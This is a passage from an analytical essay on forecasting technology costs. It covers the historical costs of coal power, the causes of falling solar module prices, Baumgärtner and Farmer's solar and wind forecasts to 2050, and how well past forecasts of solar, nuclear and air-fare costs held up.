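For a coal plant, the formula also needs a fuel term, which is the delivered price of coal divided by the product of the coal's energy content and the plant's efficiency (the share of that energy it turns into electricity). *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) estimated each of these terms for average US plants from 1882 to 2006.

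Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of coal power fell by 90%, from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 3 cents, in 2006 dollars. The average decline was 3.3% a year. Extending this rate from 1970 would have given a cost of less than 1 cent in 2006. Instead, the cost rose by 57%, to almost 5 cents.

Higher efficiency produced 55% of the decline before 1970, but by then it had little room left to improve. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the average was 32–34%, where it stayed. The theoretical limit for a typical modern design is about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by about a third. McNerney and colleagues calculate that raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by 23%. By comparison, the tenfold improvement since the 1880s had cut the fuel needed per kilowatt-hour by 90%.

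Construction costs per kilowatt also stopped falling around 1970, and had doubled by 1987. Farmer and Lafond, summarizing this work, put the turning point at about 1980. Pollution controls explain part of the increase. One study cited by McNerney and colleagues found that equipment to remove sulphur added about 15% to the cost of a plant, and cooling towers about 6%. Nobody has fully explained the rest. Levelized cost also does not measure the benefit of getting electricity from a cleaner plant.

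McNerney and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the price of coal followed a random walk with zero drift. They argue that commodity prices should behave this way because traders who foresaw a large rise would buy and hoard the commodity, which would raise its price immediately. Traders cannot hoard manufacturing know-how, so the cost of a manufactured product can fall predictably for decades.

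McNerney and colleagues conclude that coal prices set a "fluctuating floor" under the cost of coal power. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total, so even if plants cost nothing to build or run, the total would fall by only 60% at the same coal price. They call this a hard bound, but it moves with the price of coal. With the yearly volatility of 8% that McNerney and colleagues estimated, a 90% range for the coal price 25 years ahead runs from about half of today's price to almost double. Between 1968 and 1978, higher coal prices alone raised the cost of generation by 64%.

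### Why solar modules became cheaper

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) divides the cost of a solar module into three parts. The last covers labour, electricity, maintenance and factory equipment, all of which cost less per module in a larger factory. The table gives the paper's estimates per watt, in 2015 dollars, and the yearly declines they imply.

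| Part | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Yearly fall, 1980–2001 | Yearly fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $10.88 | $0.56 | $0.14 | 13% | 12% |
| Other materials | $9.17 | $1.19 | $0.56 | 9% | 7% |
| Labour, equipment and other factory costs | $9.01 | $2.33 | $0.38 | 6% | 15% |
| Total | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 | 9% | 11% |

After 2001, the total cost fell faster because factory costs began to fall much faster. This outweighed the effect of the slowest-falling part, which had grown to 57% of the total by 2001 and would otherwise have slowed the decline. The typical factory grew from 13 megawatts of modules a year in 2001 to 1,000 megawatts in 2012.

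A forecaster in 2001 who extended each part at its own past rate would have predicted a total cost of $1.67 in 2012. Extending the total at its past rate would have given $1.46, closer to the actual $1.08. Splitting a cost into parts accounts for changes in their shares of the total, but not for changes in their individual rates.

To find out what caused the decline, Kavlak and colleagues traced each part to measurable variables such as the price of silicon, the thickness of the wafers and the share of sunlight that a module converts to electricity. Several variables multiply one another, so the saving from one depends on the others. If two changes each halve a $100 cost, whichever comes first saves $50 and the other saves $25. Kavlak and colleagues avoid choosing an order by giving each variable a contribution of:

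contribution = representative cost × change in the logarithm of the variable's effect

The representative cost of a part is its change in cost divided by the change in the natural logarithm of its cost. For the three parts between 1980 and 2001, the representative costs add up to about $12.30 a watt. Module efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, which divides the cost by 1.625, and the logarithm of 1.625 is 0.486. Multiplying $12.30 by 0.486 gives about $6, or 24% of the $25 decline, which made efficiency the largest single cause in this period.

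The share of the decline attributed to each cause depends heavily on the cost model, although MIT News reported that the analysis had "pinpointed what caused the savings". Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, whereas Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8%. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as factories grow, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials.

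Linking changes in these variables to human effort takes more judgement. Kavlak and colleagues classified gains in efficiency, wafer size and silicon use as research, which made research the most important cause overall. They also attributed half of the research gains to policies that expanded the market. They assumed the figure of half, basing it loosely on the share of research that companies paid for, because their data could not separate private research from public.

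Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. His objection doesn't affect the accounting, since thinner wafers saved silicon whatever led to them, but it is a good reason not to treat a share as a prediction of what would have happened without a particular policy or laboratory.

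### Shares of dollars and shares of a percentage decline

Larger factories account for 8% of the fall in module costs before 2001, 36% of the fall after 2001 and 11% of the fall over the whole period. The overall share is low because $25 of the $28 decline came before 2001. The later period matters much more in percentage terms than it does in dollars, since costs fell about sevenfold before 2001 and almost fourfold afterwards. Weighting each period by its fall in log cost raises the share of larger factories from 11% to about 19%.

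The same choice explains Baumgärtner and Farmer's claim that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the decline in the cost of solar energy. They estimate that solar electricity became 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005 and another ten times cheaper since then. Chinese modules cost about a sixth as much as modules in protected markets such as Japan. From this price gap, they infer that China accounts for about half of the recent tenfold fall, and they divide the resulting factor of 5 by the total factor of 10,000.

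On these figures, solar electricity that costs $1 today cost $10 in 2005 and $10,000 in 1957. If it would cost $5 today without China, China's share of the decline depends on the starting year and on how the decline is measured.

| Starting year | Share of the dollars saved per unit | Share of the fall in log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0.04% | 17% |
| 2005 | 44% | 70% |

The claim therefore holds for dollars saved per unit since 1957, when almost nobody was buying solar power. The logarithmic share is the relevant one for explaining an annual improvement rate, because a fall from $5 to $1 counts as much as a fall from $5,000 to $1,000. China's contribution on that measure is about 350 times 0.05%.

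The factor of 5 is doubtful. It is a ratio of module prices, but Baumgärtner and Farmer apply it to the cost of electricity. In their 2023 data, modules cost $260 per kilowatt and the balance of system $300–900. If modules cost five times as much and the balance of system stayed at $600, the whole solar farm would cost 2.2 times as much, and China's logarithmic share since 1957 would be about 9%. Japanese prices may also overstate what the world would have paid without Chinese factories, because protection from competition can keep prices high.

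### Forecasts for solar and wind to 2050

Baumgärtner and Farmer published their forecasts in November 2026. They collected about 20,000 data points on national costs, some going back 70 years, for 65 countries with solar power and 68 with onshore wind, though their methods section gives 102 and 111. Rich countries supply most of the data, and some of the figures given as levelized costs are contract prices or guaranteed tariffs.

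| Part | Average yearly change |
|---|---|
| Solar modules | 12% fall |
| Solar balance of system | 12% fall |
| Wind turbines | 4% fall |
| Wind balance of system | No trend |

They attribute the difference to wind turbines becoming cheaper per kilowatt largely by getting bigger, which made them harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so installers could standardize their work.

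The most important result is that wind's balance-of-system costs show no significant decline, but the data behind it are indirect. Few sources report these costs separately, so Baumgärtner and Farmer subtract turbine prices from the total cost of a wind farm, and any error in the turbine price carries over into the result. They assume that developers buy turbines a year and a half before a farm opens, but delays from zero to three years gave similar results. None produced a decline significant at the 5% level, and the main estimate for a country's own experience implies a learning rate of only 1.5%.

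If the balance of system stays at its long-run average of about $450 per kilowatt, wind power can't cost less than about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. That average has not fallen so far, but no physical law prevents it from falling. The floor also depends on financing and running costs, which for wind came to 12% of the investment each year in the 2022 data. At 9%, with the same balance-of-system cost, the floor would be about $26.

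For 2050, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a median of $43 per megawatt-hour for wind and $8 for solar. The solar forecast implies a fall of about 8.5% a year from the 2022 average across countries of $97. A fall of 12% a year would bring the cost below $3 by 2050.

A likely reason is that the paper describes the forecast in two ways. Baumgärtner and Farmer present it as an exponential trend in the main text, but in the methods section they describe experience curves with solar deployment growing by 30% a year. At that growth rate, their exponent for the solar balance of system implies that its cost falls about 9% a year, which is close to the rate needed to produce the $8 figure.

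They also consider such growth unlikely to last, since at that rate solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. With experience curves and more plausible deployment, the median forecast for solar rises to $12–15. If production drives costs down, this range is a better forecast than $8. Solar would still be far cheaper than wind, and the change in deployment has little effect on the wind forecast.

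### Apparent trends in output and financing

Baumgärtner and Farmer hold output per kilowatt and financing costs constant in their forecasts, although both seemed to be improving.

The average output of a kilowatt of capacity has risen, especially for wind, but there was no significant trend within individual countries. The average rose mainly because more countries entered the data. If the data begin with a country whose wind farms produce 2.0 megawatt-hours per kilowatt and later add one that produces 3.0, the average rises by 25%. With the same investment per kilowatt and the same financing, electricity appears to become 20% cheaper, although neither country has improved. The same mix effect lowers airline yield when passengers shift to longer flights.

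Wind developers' estimates before construction also show output rising, but records of the electricity generated do not. A levelized cost based on those estimates will therefore overstate progress. However, the evidence for a flat trend is weaker for wind than for solar, and taller turbines may have raised output in some countries.

Financing costs fell as interest rates dropped between the 1990s and 2020, with capital recovery factors declining by about 1% a year in most countries. For a solar farm with a factor of 8% and running costs of 1%, another 25 years of that trend would cut the cost of electricity by about 20%. After 2022, interest rates rose sharply and the trend reversed. A forecaster who had fitted one rate to the levelized cost would have projected the fall in interest rates forward along with the progress in manufacturing.

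Output and financing also explain much of the difference in costs between countries. For solar, about half of the variation in 2022 came from output, a quarter from financing and a quarter from investment costs. For wind, financing was the largest source, at about 40%. A poor country with plenty of wind might therefore lower its costs more by borrowing at lower rates than by buying cheaper turbines.

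### When splitting a cost improves the forecast

When data are scarce, estimating a separate rate for each part can add more error than it removes. Baumgärtner and Farmer used hindcasts to compare their split forecasts of levelized cost with simpler ones, but had too little data to show a significant difference. They also could not usefully test their global forecasts for the individual parts, because each part had only one short history. For these forecasts, they rely on earlier tests of the same methods on dozens of other technologies.

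They also report that the parts explain 99% of the variation in national levelized costs. This shows the data fit the formula, but it is only weak evidence about forecasting. Some of the fit also comes from how they built the data, since they estimated solar output partly from the levelized costs themselves.

The best evidence for forecasting the parts of a cost separately comes from a simulation by Baumgärtner and Farmer. They created 5,000 pairs of artificial cost histories and forecast the total 15 years ahead, both directly and by adding up separate forecasts of the two parts. When both parts fell at about 10% a year, as for solar, the direct forecast was slightly better with short histories, and the difference disappeared with more than 25 years of data. When one part fell at 10% a year and the other fluctuated around a constant level, as for wind, the separate forecasts were clearly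 better even with short histories.

The simulation assumes that each part of the cost will keep changing as it has in the past, but the factory costs of solar modules did not do so after 2001. The simulation also exaggerates the contrast for wind, because real turbine costs fell by only 4% a year.

To see how much the choice of forecast matters at the observed rates, suppose a wind farm's turbine costs $700 per kilowatt and the balance of system costs $450. The simple forecast assumes the total will keep falling by 3% a year, the rate Baumgärtner and Farmer found for total wind investment.

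| Forecast of investment per kilowatt | Today | In 25 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine falls 4% a year, balance of system stays flat | $1,150 | $702 | $541 |
| Total falls 3% a year | $1,150 | $537 | $251 |

For solar, both parts of the cost fall at 12% a year, so splitting them doesn't change the median forecast. Splitting is still useful for a country whose installation costs are unusual. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that such differences shrink over time, by about 15% a year for solar in logarithmic terms. A country where the balance of system is twice as expensive as the world average today could expect it to be about 36% more expensive than average in five years.

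### Starting costs in climate-economy models

Baumgärtner and Farmer also compared their forecasts with scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together. The UN's climate panel collects these scenarios, and governments use them to plan emission cuts. For US solar farms in 2040, 85% of the scenarios had higher investment costs than the median forecast for the same amount of solar capacity. For wind, the scenarios were spread fairly evenly around the median.

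Most of the gap for solar came from out-of-date starting costs. Many teams had built their scenarios before 2020 and overestimated what solar farms would cost that year. If a model starts at $1,500 per kilowatt when the true cost is $1,000, its forecast will be 50% too high in every later year, even if its rate of decline is right.

When Baumgärtner and Farmer rescaled each scenario to the actual 2020 cost, only 25% remained above their own median forecast. They describe this as good alignment, but most of the rescaled scenarios project somewhat cheaper solar power than that forecast, so the modellers' assumptions about future progress were, if anything, slightly more optimistic than the historical trend.

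### Deciding which experience counts

A forecaster who applies experience curves to the parts of a cost has to choose whose production to count for each part. In *The structure of technological learning* (April 2026), Atouife and Jenkins examine this choice for hydrogen electrolysers. They separate the stack, where the reaction takes place, from the supporting equipment and from engineering and construction.

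Manufacturers sell two main types of stack. The older alkaline type has about 24 gigawatts of cumulative production, and the newer membrane type has about 1 gigawatt. Atouife and Jenkins give both types a learning rate of 20%. In their example, halving the cost of a membrane stack from $600 to $300 per kilowatt requires about 3.1 doublings of cumulative production.

If each type has its own experience curve, the membrane type reaches that point at about 9 gigawatts, after about $3 billion of spending on stacks. If the two types share one curve, the spending is about $60 billion, which is higher only because the doublings are counted from the much larger combined total.

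The twentyfold gap depends on using the same learning rate in both cases. Estimating the rates from past costs would narrow the gap, because the fewer times a total has doubled, the higher the estimated rate. But nobody can reliably estimate the rate for a new technology with little cost history.

Supporting equipment and construction work make up most of the cost of an electrolyser project. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% and a US target of $1,000 per kilowatt for these parts. If Americans learn only from their own projects, the US has to build about 54 gigawatts and spend $64 billion to reach the target. If they learn from projects worldwide, the world has to build about 189 gigawatts and spend $224 billion, but other countries would pay for much of it.

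National solar installation costs have moved towards the world average, which gives some support to the idea that countries share experience. Baumgärtner and Farmer's hindcasts of these costs were least accurate when they gave each country its own learning rate. With one common rate, hindcasts based on national production were about as accurate as those based on world production. National and world solar capacity grew together, so the data could not show which of them lowered the costs.

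## How forecasts have held up over the decades

Hindcasts let researchers test a method on thousands of forecasts using only past data, but the researchers choose the technologies and the formula after the outcomes are known. Farmer and Lafond even set their correction for carried-over shocks by looking at the errors it had to explain. Someone who publishes a forecast in advance can't use the outcomes in this way. Such forecasts are much rarer, and most of those that anyone has checked concern solar power.

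### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on cost series lasting from 10 to 39 years, mostly for chemicals, computer hardware and energy.

| Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Exponential trend | Time |
| Experience curve | Cumulative production |
| Lagged experience curve | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
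| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time |

For each past year, the researchers fitted every formula to the data available by then and forecast the cost in each later year on record. They measured the error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead.

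Suppose the square root of the error starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.45 after ten years and 0.70 after 20. Squaring these values gives errors of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.49 in base-10 logarithms, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.1 at the start, 1.6 after ten years and 3.1 after 20. Nagy and colleagues chose the straight line because it fitted the errors well, whereas the random-walk error formula is derived from an assumption about how costs move.

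The choice of formula made little difference to forecast accuracy, although Goddard's did worse at short horizons and the Sinclair formula at long ones. The experience curve beat the time trend slightly at long horizons, with borderline statistical significance, but it had the advantage of using manufacturers' actual later production figures. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

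Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula from the final comparison because it produced large and erratic forecast errors, even though it fitted past data well. This is typical of a formula flexible enough to fit noise. Suppose cost has fallen at 5% a year while cumulative production has grown at 10%, both as continuous rates. All three combinations below fit that history.

| Experience exponent | Yearly effect of everything else | Forecast if production growth slips to 9% |
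|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% fall | 5% fall |
| 0.5 | None | 4.5% fall |
| 5 | 45% rise | No change |

Production never grows quite this steadily, so a regression will give one estimate of how much time and experience each contribute, but that estimate may depend on a few noisy years. Even when both affect costs, as they seem to have done in wartime production, a forecast may be more accurate if it uses only one of them.

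Farmer and Lafond point out that the near tie in forecast accuracy between time trends and experience curves came from fitting fixed lines, which they consider the weaker method. But Lafond and colleagues later found much the same result with random walks, so the tie doesn't seem to depend on the method.

### Solar forecasts published in advance

*Not wanted, not needed* (Farmer and Makhijani, September 2010) argued against building new US reactors and estimated that about $100 billion of additional solar capacity would make solar power cheaper than coal. Large-scale solar then cost about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour and coal 7–8 cents. The paper gave no date for this, so the estimate is hard to score. In 2013 the global average for solar was still about 17.7 cents, according to an International Energy Agency figure that Farmer and Lafond used. But the cheapest German plants had reached about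 9 cents, and a developer in Dubai soon offered 6 cents. Solar therefore became competitive in some places years before it did on average.

Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from residential solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the typical size of an error, so they are narrower than a 90% or 95% range would be.

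Comparing the forecast with later costs requires adjusting for inflation and system size. If the forecast is in 2009 dollars, its figure for 2020 is about 7 cents in 2020 dollars, after inflation of about 20%. The best later data cover solar farms. Nagy and colleagues say that power from industrial-scale systems typically costs two-thirds as much as power from residential ones. Baumgärtner and Farmer found an average of 9.7 cents across countries in 2022, equivalent to about 15 cents for a household.

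| Residential solar, 2020 dollars | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by Nagy and colleagues | 7 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Range | 3.6–14 cents | 0.5–13 cents |
| Estimate from later data | 15 cents (for 2022) | 7 cents |

On this rough estimate, the 2020 forecast was about half the actual average, and the outcome was just outside the range. The result depends heavily on location and financing. The solar farm in the levelized cost example, which had cheap financing and a fairly sunny site, produced electricity for 5 cents. The same conversion raises this to 7.5 cents for a household, almost exactly the forecast. Many countries have more expensive financing or less sun, so the forecast was about right for favourable places but much too low for the average country.

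The 2030 estimate in the table assumes costs fall 8.5% a year from 2022, as Baumgärtner and Farmer's long-run forecast implies. The 2030 forecast would then be too low by a factor of three, but still within its very wide range.

Nagy and colleagues extended the average trend line instead of starting from the latest cost. Solar costs had recently risen because materials were expensive, so their forecast dropped sharply in its first year. They noted that industry experts expected the rise to be temporary, and it was. A random walk would have started from the higher cost and predicted more expensive electricity for 2020 than they did. That would probably have been closer to the actual cost in the average country, even though it would not have predicted that the rise was temporary.

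Farmer and Lafond's 2015 forecast of module prices has done better. Modules cost $0.26 a watt in 2023, measured in 2020 dollars. That is about $0.23 in the 2013 dollars the forecast used, or roughly 22% below its median. Their error formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.73 in log terms for a ten-year forecast, so the price was only about a third of a standard deviation from the median.

A 2015 forecast gave solar modules about a 5% chance of being back at their 2013 price in 2030. For that to happen, the price would have to rise about 3.5-fold from its 2023 level, and the same model run from 2023 puts the chance below 0.1%. Still, one outcome is weak evidence of whether 5% was the right probability in 2015. Checking that would take dozens of similar forecasts. If their probabilities were right, about one in 20 of the outcomes given a 5% chance should occur.

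Farmer and Lafond's projection of solar production will probably fare worse. They presented it as a simple extrapolation without an error range, and it suggested that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Baumgärtner and Farmer give 2036 as the date for solar and wind to supply all useful energy. If the two grow by 30% a year to reach that point, they would together supply roughly a tenth of useful energy in 2027.

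### Trends compared with expert surveys

Governments often ask experts what a technology will cost, especially when it has little history to extrapolate. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask each expert for a range of possible costs as well as a best guess. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such surveys with four statistical methods based on time or deployment. For six energy technologies, they generated forecasts from various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019.

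The statistical methods did better. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Their medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study that quotes its authors. But both approaches were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

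The comparison gives the statistical methods some advantage, because the experts made their forecasts in advance while Meng and colleagues ran the statistical forecasts afterwards. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead. The technologies also belonged to one sector in a period when governments were supporting clean energy, so the six results are not independent. The authors warn against concluding that statistical methods are better in most cases.

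Fear of ridicule may make experts cautious. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar had achieved it. Experts do respond to new evidence, however. When researchers repeated a survey on wind power after five years of falling costs, experts expected lower costs than before, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Such revisions improve later forecasts, but they come too late for plans that governments based on the earlier ones.

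Experts may be more useful when researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a component's design is and how much it must be changed for each customer, then matched the answers to learning rates of existing technologies with similar traits. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging for technologies with no cost record, but wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily, and the test covered only three technologies with well-known histories.

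Meng and colleagues also published 2030 cost forecasts for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were again generally narrower than those from the statistical methods. The statistical methods gave lower costs than the experts for modular technologies, which manufacturers build in many small units, and higher costs for less modular ones. If the expert surveys have the same weakness as before, actual costs will fall outside their ranges too often.

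### Trends compared with energy models

Integrated assessment models, which governments use to plan emission cuts, did much worse on solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

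| Assumption | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Average model projection (2.6% a year) | 77 |
| Faster than any model projection (6% a year) | 54 |
| Long-run trend for solar modules (10% a year) | 35 |
| Actual fall (15% a year) | 20 |

The average projection was nearly four times the actual cost. Extending the module trend would also have overestimated the cost, but by a factor of less than two. These results are consistent with the over-optimistic forecast for household electricity because construction is only one part of the cost of electricity, and 2010 was a favourable starting year, as solar costs had recently been above their trend.

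Most of these models did use experience curves. According to Way and colleagues, modellers commonly combine them with limits on how fast companies can build and floors below which costs cannot fall. Without such constraints, a model that accounts for how building solar power lowers its future cost may add impossible amounts at once. But modellers had little evidence for where to set the constraints, and actual solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors.

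Modellers also describe their results as projections of what would happen under certain assumptions, not forecasts. That is a fair defence of the modellers, but a weaker one of anyone who used the projected costs to decide whether solar power was affordable. Way and colleagues found that the projected costs of solar electricity were consistently too high, even in the models' most optimistic scenarios. The models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

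Way and colleagues tested their own method with hindcasts of solar, wind, battery and electrolyser costs. Most later solar, wind and battery costs fell within the 95% ranges, but the electrolyser forecasts were less accurate. The hindcasts used the deployment that actually followed, which the modelling teams did not know when they made their projections. Way and colleagues also say that a 2010 experience-curve forecast of solar costs, published alongside the argument against reactors, was far more accurate for 2020 than any model projection. Farmer was an author of both works, but the forecast was public ten years before the outcome.

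Their new forecasts extend to 2050 and give a 95% range of about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour for solar electricity if the world quickly replaces fossil fuels. The researchers fitted the experience curve to the whole levelized cost and called this an advantage because it captured past trends in interest rates. Those trends reversed in 2022, the year they published the forecasts, but the range is wide enough to allow for such a setback.

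*Clean technology cost projections* cites recent evidence that many projections of solar power and battery costs are still too high.

### Nuclear power

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. According to Farmer and Makhijani, building a US reactor cost about $1,000 per kilowatt in 1970 and $5,000–9,000 in the 1990s. The last reactor of that era, completed in 1996, took 23 years to build.

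Errors in the same direction for decades mean that forecasters kept giving too little weight to the historical record. Farmer and Lafond suggest that vested interests can bias expert forecasts in general. Farmer and Makhijani, who were campaigning against new reactors, list reasons why reactor costs rose, including swings in interest rates and design changes that regulators required for safety. They also say that suppliers sold early reactors at a loss to win customers. The early prices therefore understated what reactors cost to build, and part of the later increase came from the end of those discounts.

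A trend forecast would not have helped in the early years of nuclear power, when there was almost no cost record to extend. Later, it would at least have correctly predicted that costs would rise. Over the 20 years in Farmer and Lafond's nuclear series, log cost rose by an average of 0.13 a year. But that rate implies an almost twelvefold increase over the series, while they describe the overall increase as two- or threefold. The rate is calculated from only the first and last years, and the cost in any year depends on which few plants opened that year. Extending the rate for another decade would have predicted a further 3.7-fold increase, which could easily have been too high.

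Nuclear power also shows that an experience-curve forecast can be wrong even when production grows quickly. Way and colleagues note that nuclear energy grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar, wind and batteries have grown recently. An analyst who predicted production perfectly but assumed a typical learning rate would have wrongly forecast a large fall in cost.

### The 1981 forecast of air fares

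In March 1981, the Lockheed forecaster George Sarames predicted that real US air fares would rise by 1.5% a year through 1982 and then fall by 1% a year until 1985. He expected the fall only if fuel prices rose no more than 5% a year faster than inflation, operating efficiency kept improving as it had from 1975 to 1980, and airlines filled 63% of their seats, up from less than 60%.

In *The Fuel Crises and Deregulation*, Sarames compared the forecast with the 1982 figures once they were available. The table gives costs per seat-mile in 1979 cents.

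| Cost | Forecast for 1982 | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 2.30 | 1.65 | 28% lower |
| Crew, maintenance and other aircraft costs | 1.53 | 1.43 | 7% lower |
| Sales, passenger service and other indirect costs | 2.82 | 2.88 | 2% higher |
| Total | 6.65 | 5.96 | 10% lower |

The total without fuel was within 1% of the forecast, partly because some errors cancelled out. Maintenance cost about 13% less than expected, while promotion and sales cost 10% more, as airlines competed for passengers after deregulation.

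Nearly all of the error in the total came from fuel. Sarames had expected the real price of fuel to rise by 15% in 1981 and 8% in 1982, but in 1982 it fell by 11%. The industry consensus in 1981 was that real fuel prices would rise by 3–5% a year for a decade, which would have made fuel 34–63% more expensive by 1991. The fare forecast for 1982 was also wrong, because fares dropped sharply as fuel became cheaper and airlines started fare wars.

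The fuel condition held easily after 1982, since fuel costs were back to roughly their earlier level by 1983. Seat occupancy improved more slowly, from 59% in 1982 to hardly more in 1983, though it later rose far above 63%. The efficiency condition held for non-fuel costs as a whole through 1982, but growth in average plane size, one of the main factors sustaining it, stopped after 1983.

Real fares kept falling, so the direction of the forecast was right. But Sarames had assumed that fuel would keep getting more expensive, and with correct fuel prices the same method would have predicted a faster fall. Fuel made up about 28% of costs in 1982, so if its real price fell by 5% a year instead of rising by 5%, total costs would fall by nearly three percentage points more each year. A fall of exactly 1% a year would therefore have meant that something else had gone worse than expected.

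In the later paper, Sarames also predicted that deregulation would raise fares in the long run, because more airlines would share each route and so use smaller planes, which cost more per seat. Planes did get smaller, but other changes, including airlines filling more of their seats, mattered more. By 2005 fares were lower than they would have been under regulation, even on Richards's sceptical estimate.

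### Which technologies get tested

Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, and if its unit of measurement had kept the same function. Both rules are sensible, but they exclude technologies that failed within a few years and those that changed too much to be measured in a constant unit. A forecaster can't know whether a new technology will last long enough to qualify for a similar database.

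The collections also contain an unusually large share of technologies that improved. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, 80% of the technologies had become cheaper, even before they removed the ones without significant improvement. Way and colleagues, by contrast, say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture and storage, one of their examples, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The hindcasts are therefore weak evidence about whether a new technology will start to improve.

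To check their results, Farmer and Lafond repeatedly removed a random half of the technologies and found the same pattern of errors, so the result was not due to a few odd products. This check can't tell us whether the pattern holds for products that never entered the database, because both halves come from the same selected group.

Chemicals made up 39 of the 53 technologies, and many of their series end by 1972, just before the first oil shock raised the cost of the oil and gas used to make plastics and many other chemicals. Those series therefore could not test whether the hindcasts held up after the shock. Series running from 1960 to 1985 would have been a harder test.

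Evidence about long horizons is especially limited. Farmer and Lafond made 1,821 hindcasts for more than 20 years ahead, but only six technologies had long enough records.

| Technology | Years of data | Hindcasts more than 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 79 | 1,431 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 105 |
| Primary magnesium | 40 | 105 |
| Transistors | 38 | 78 |
| DRAM | 37 | 66 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 36 |

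Because longer series allow more tests, milk supplies 79% of the long-range tests and all of those more than 34 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond report that including the longer horizons did not change their results significantly, but beyond 34 years this shows only that the method worked for American milk, whose cost changed slowly and smoothly. It is weak evidence that the method can forecast the cost of fusion or batteries in 2060.

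Published forecasts are also a selected sample. Researchers chose to forecast solar power around 2010 because it already had a long record of rapid improvement, and people now cite those forecasts because solar did become cheap. Baumgärtner and Farmer acknowledge that many earlier forecasts of renewable costs proved wrong, which they attribute to a tendency to overfit. Several accurate forecasts of solar costs over the same decade are also much weaker evidence than the same number of accurate forecasts for unrelated products.
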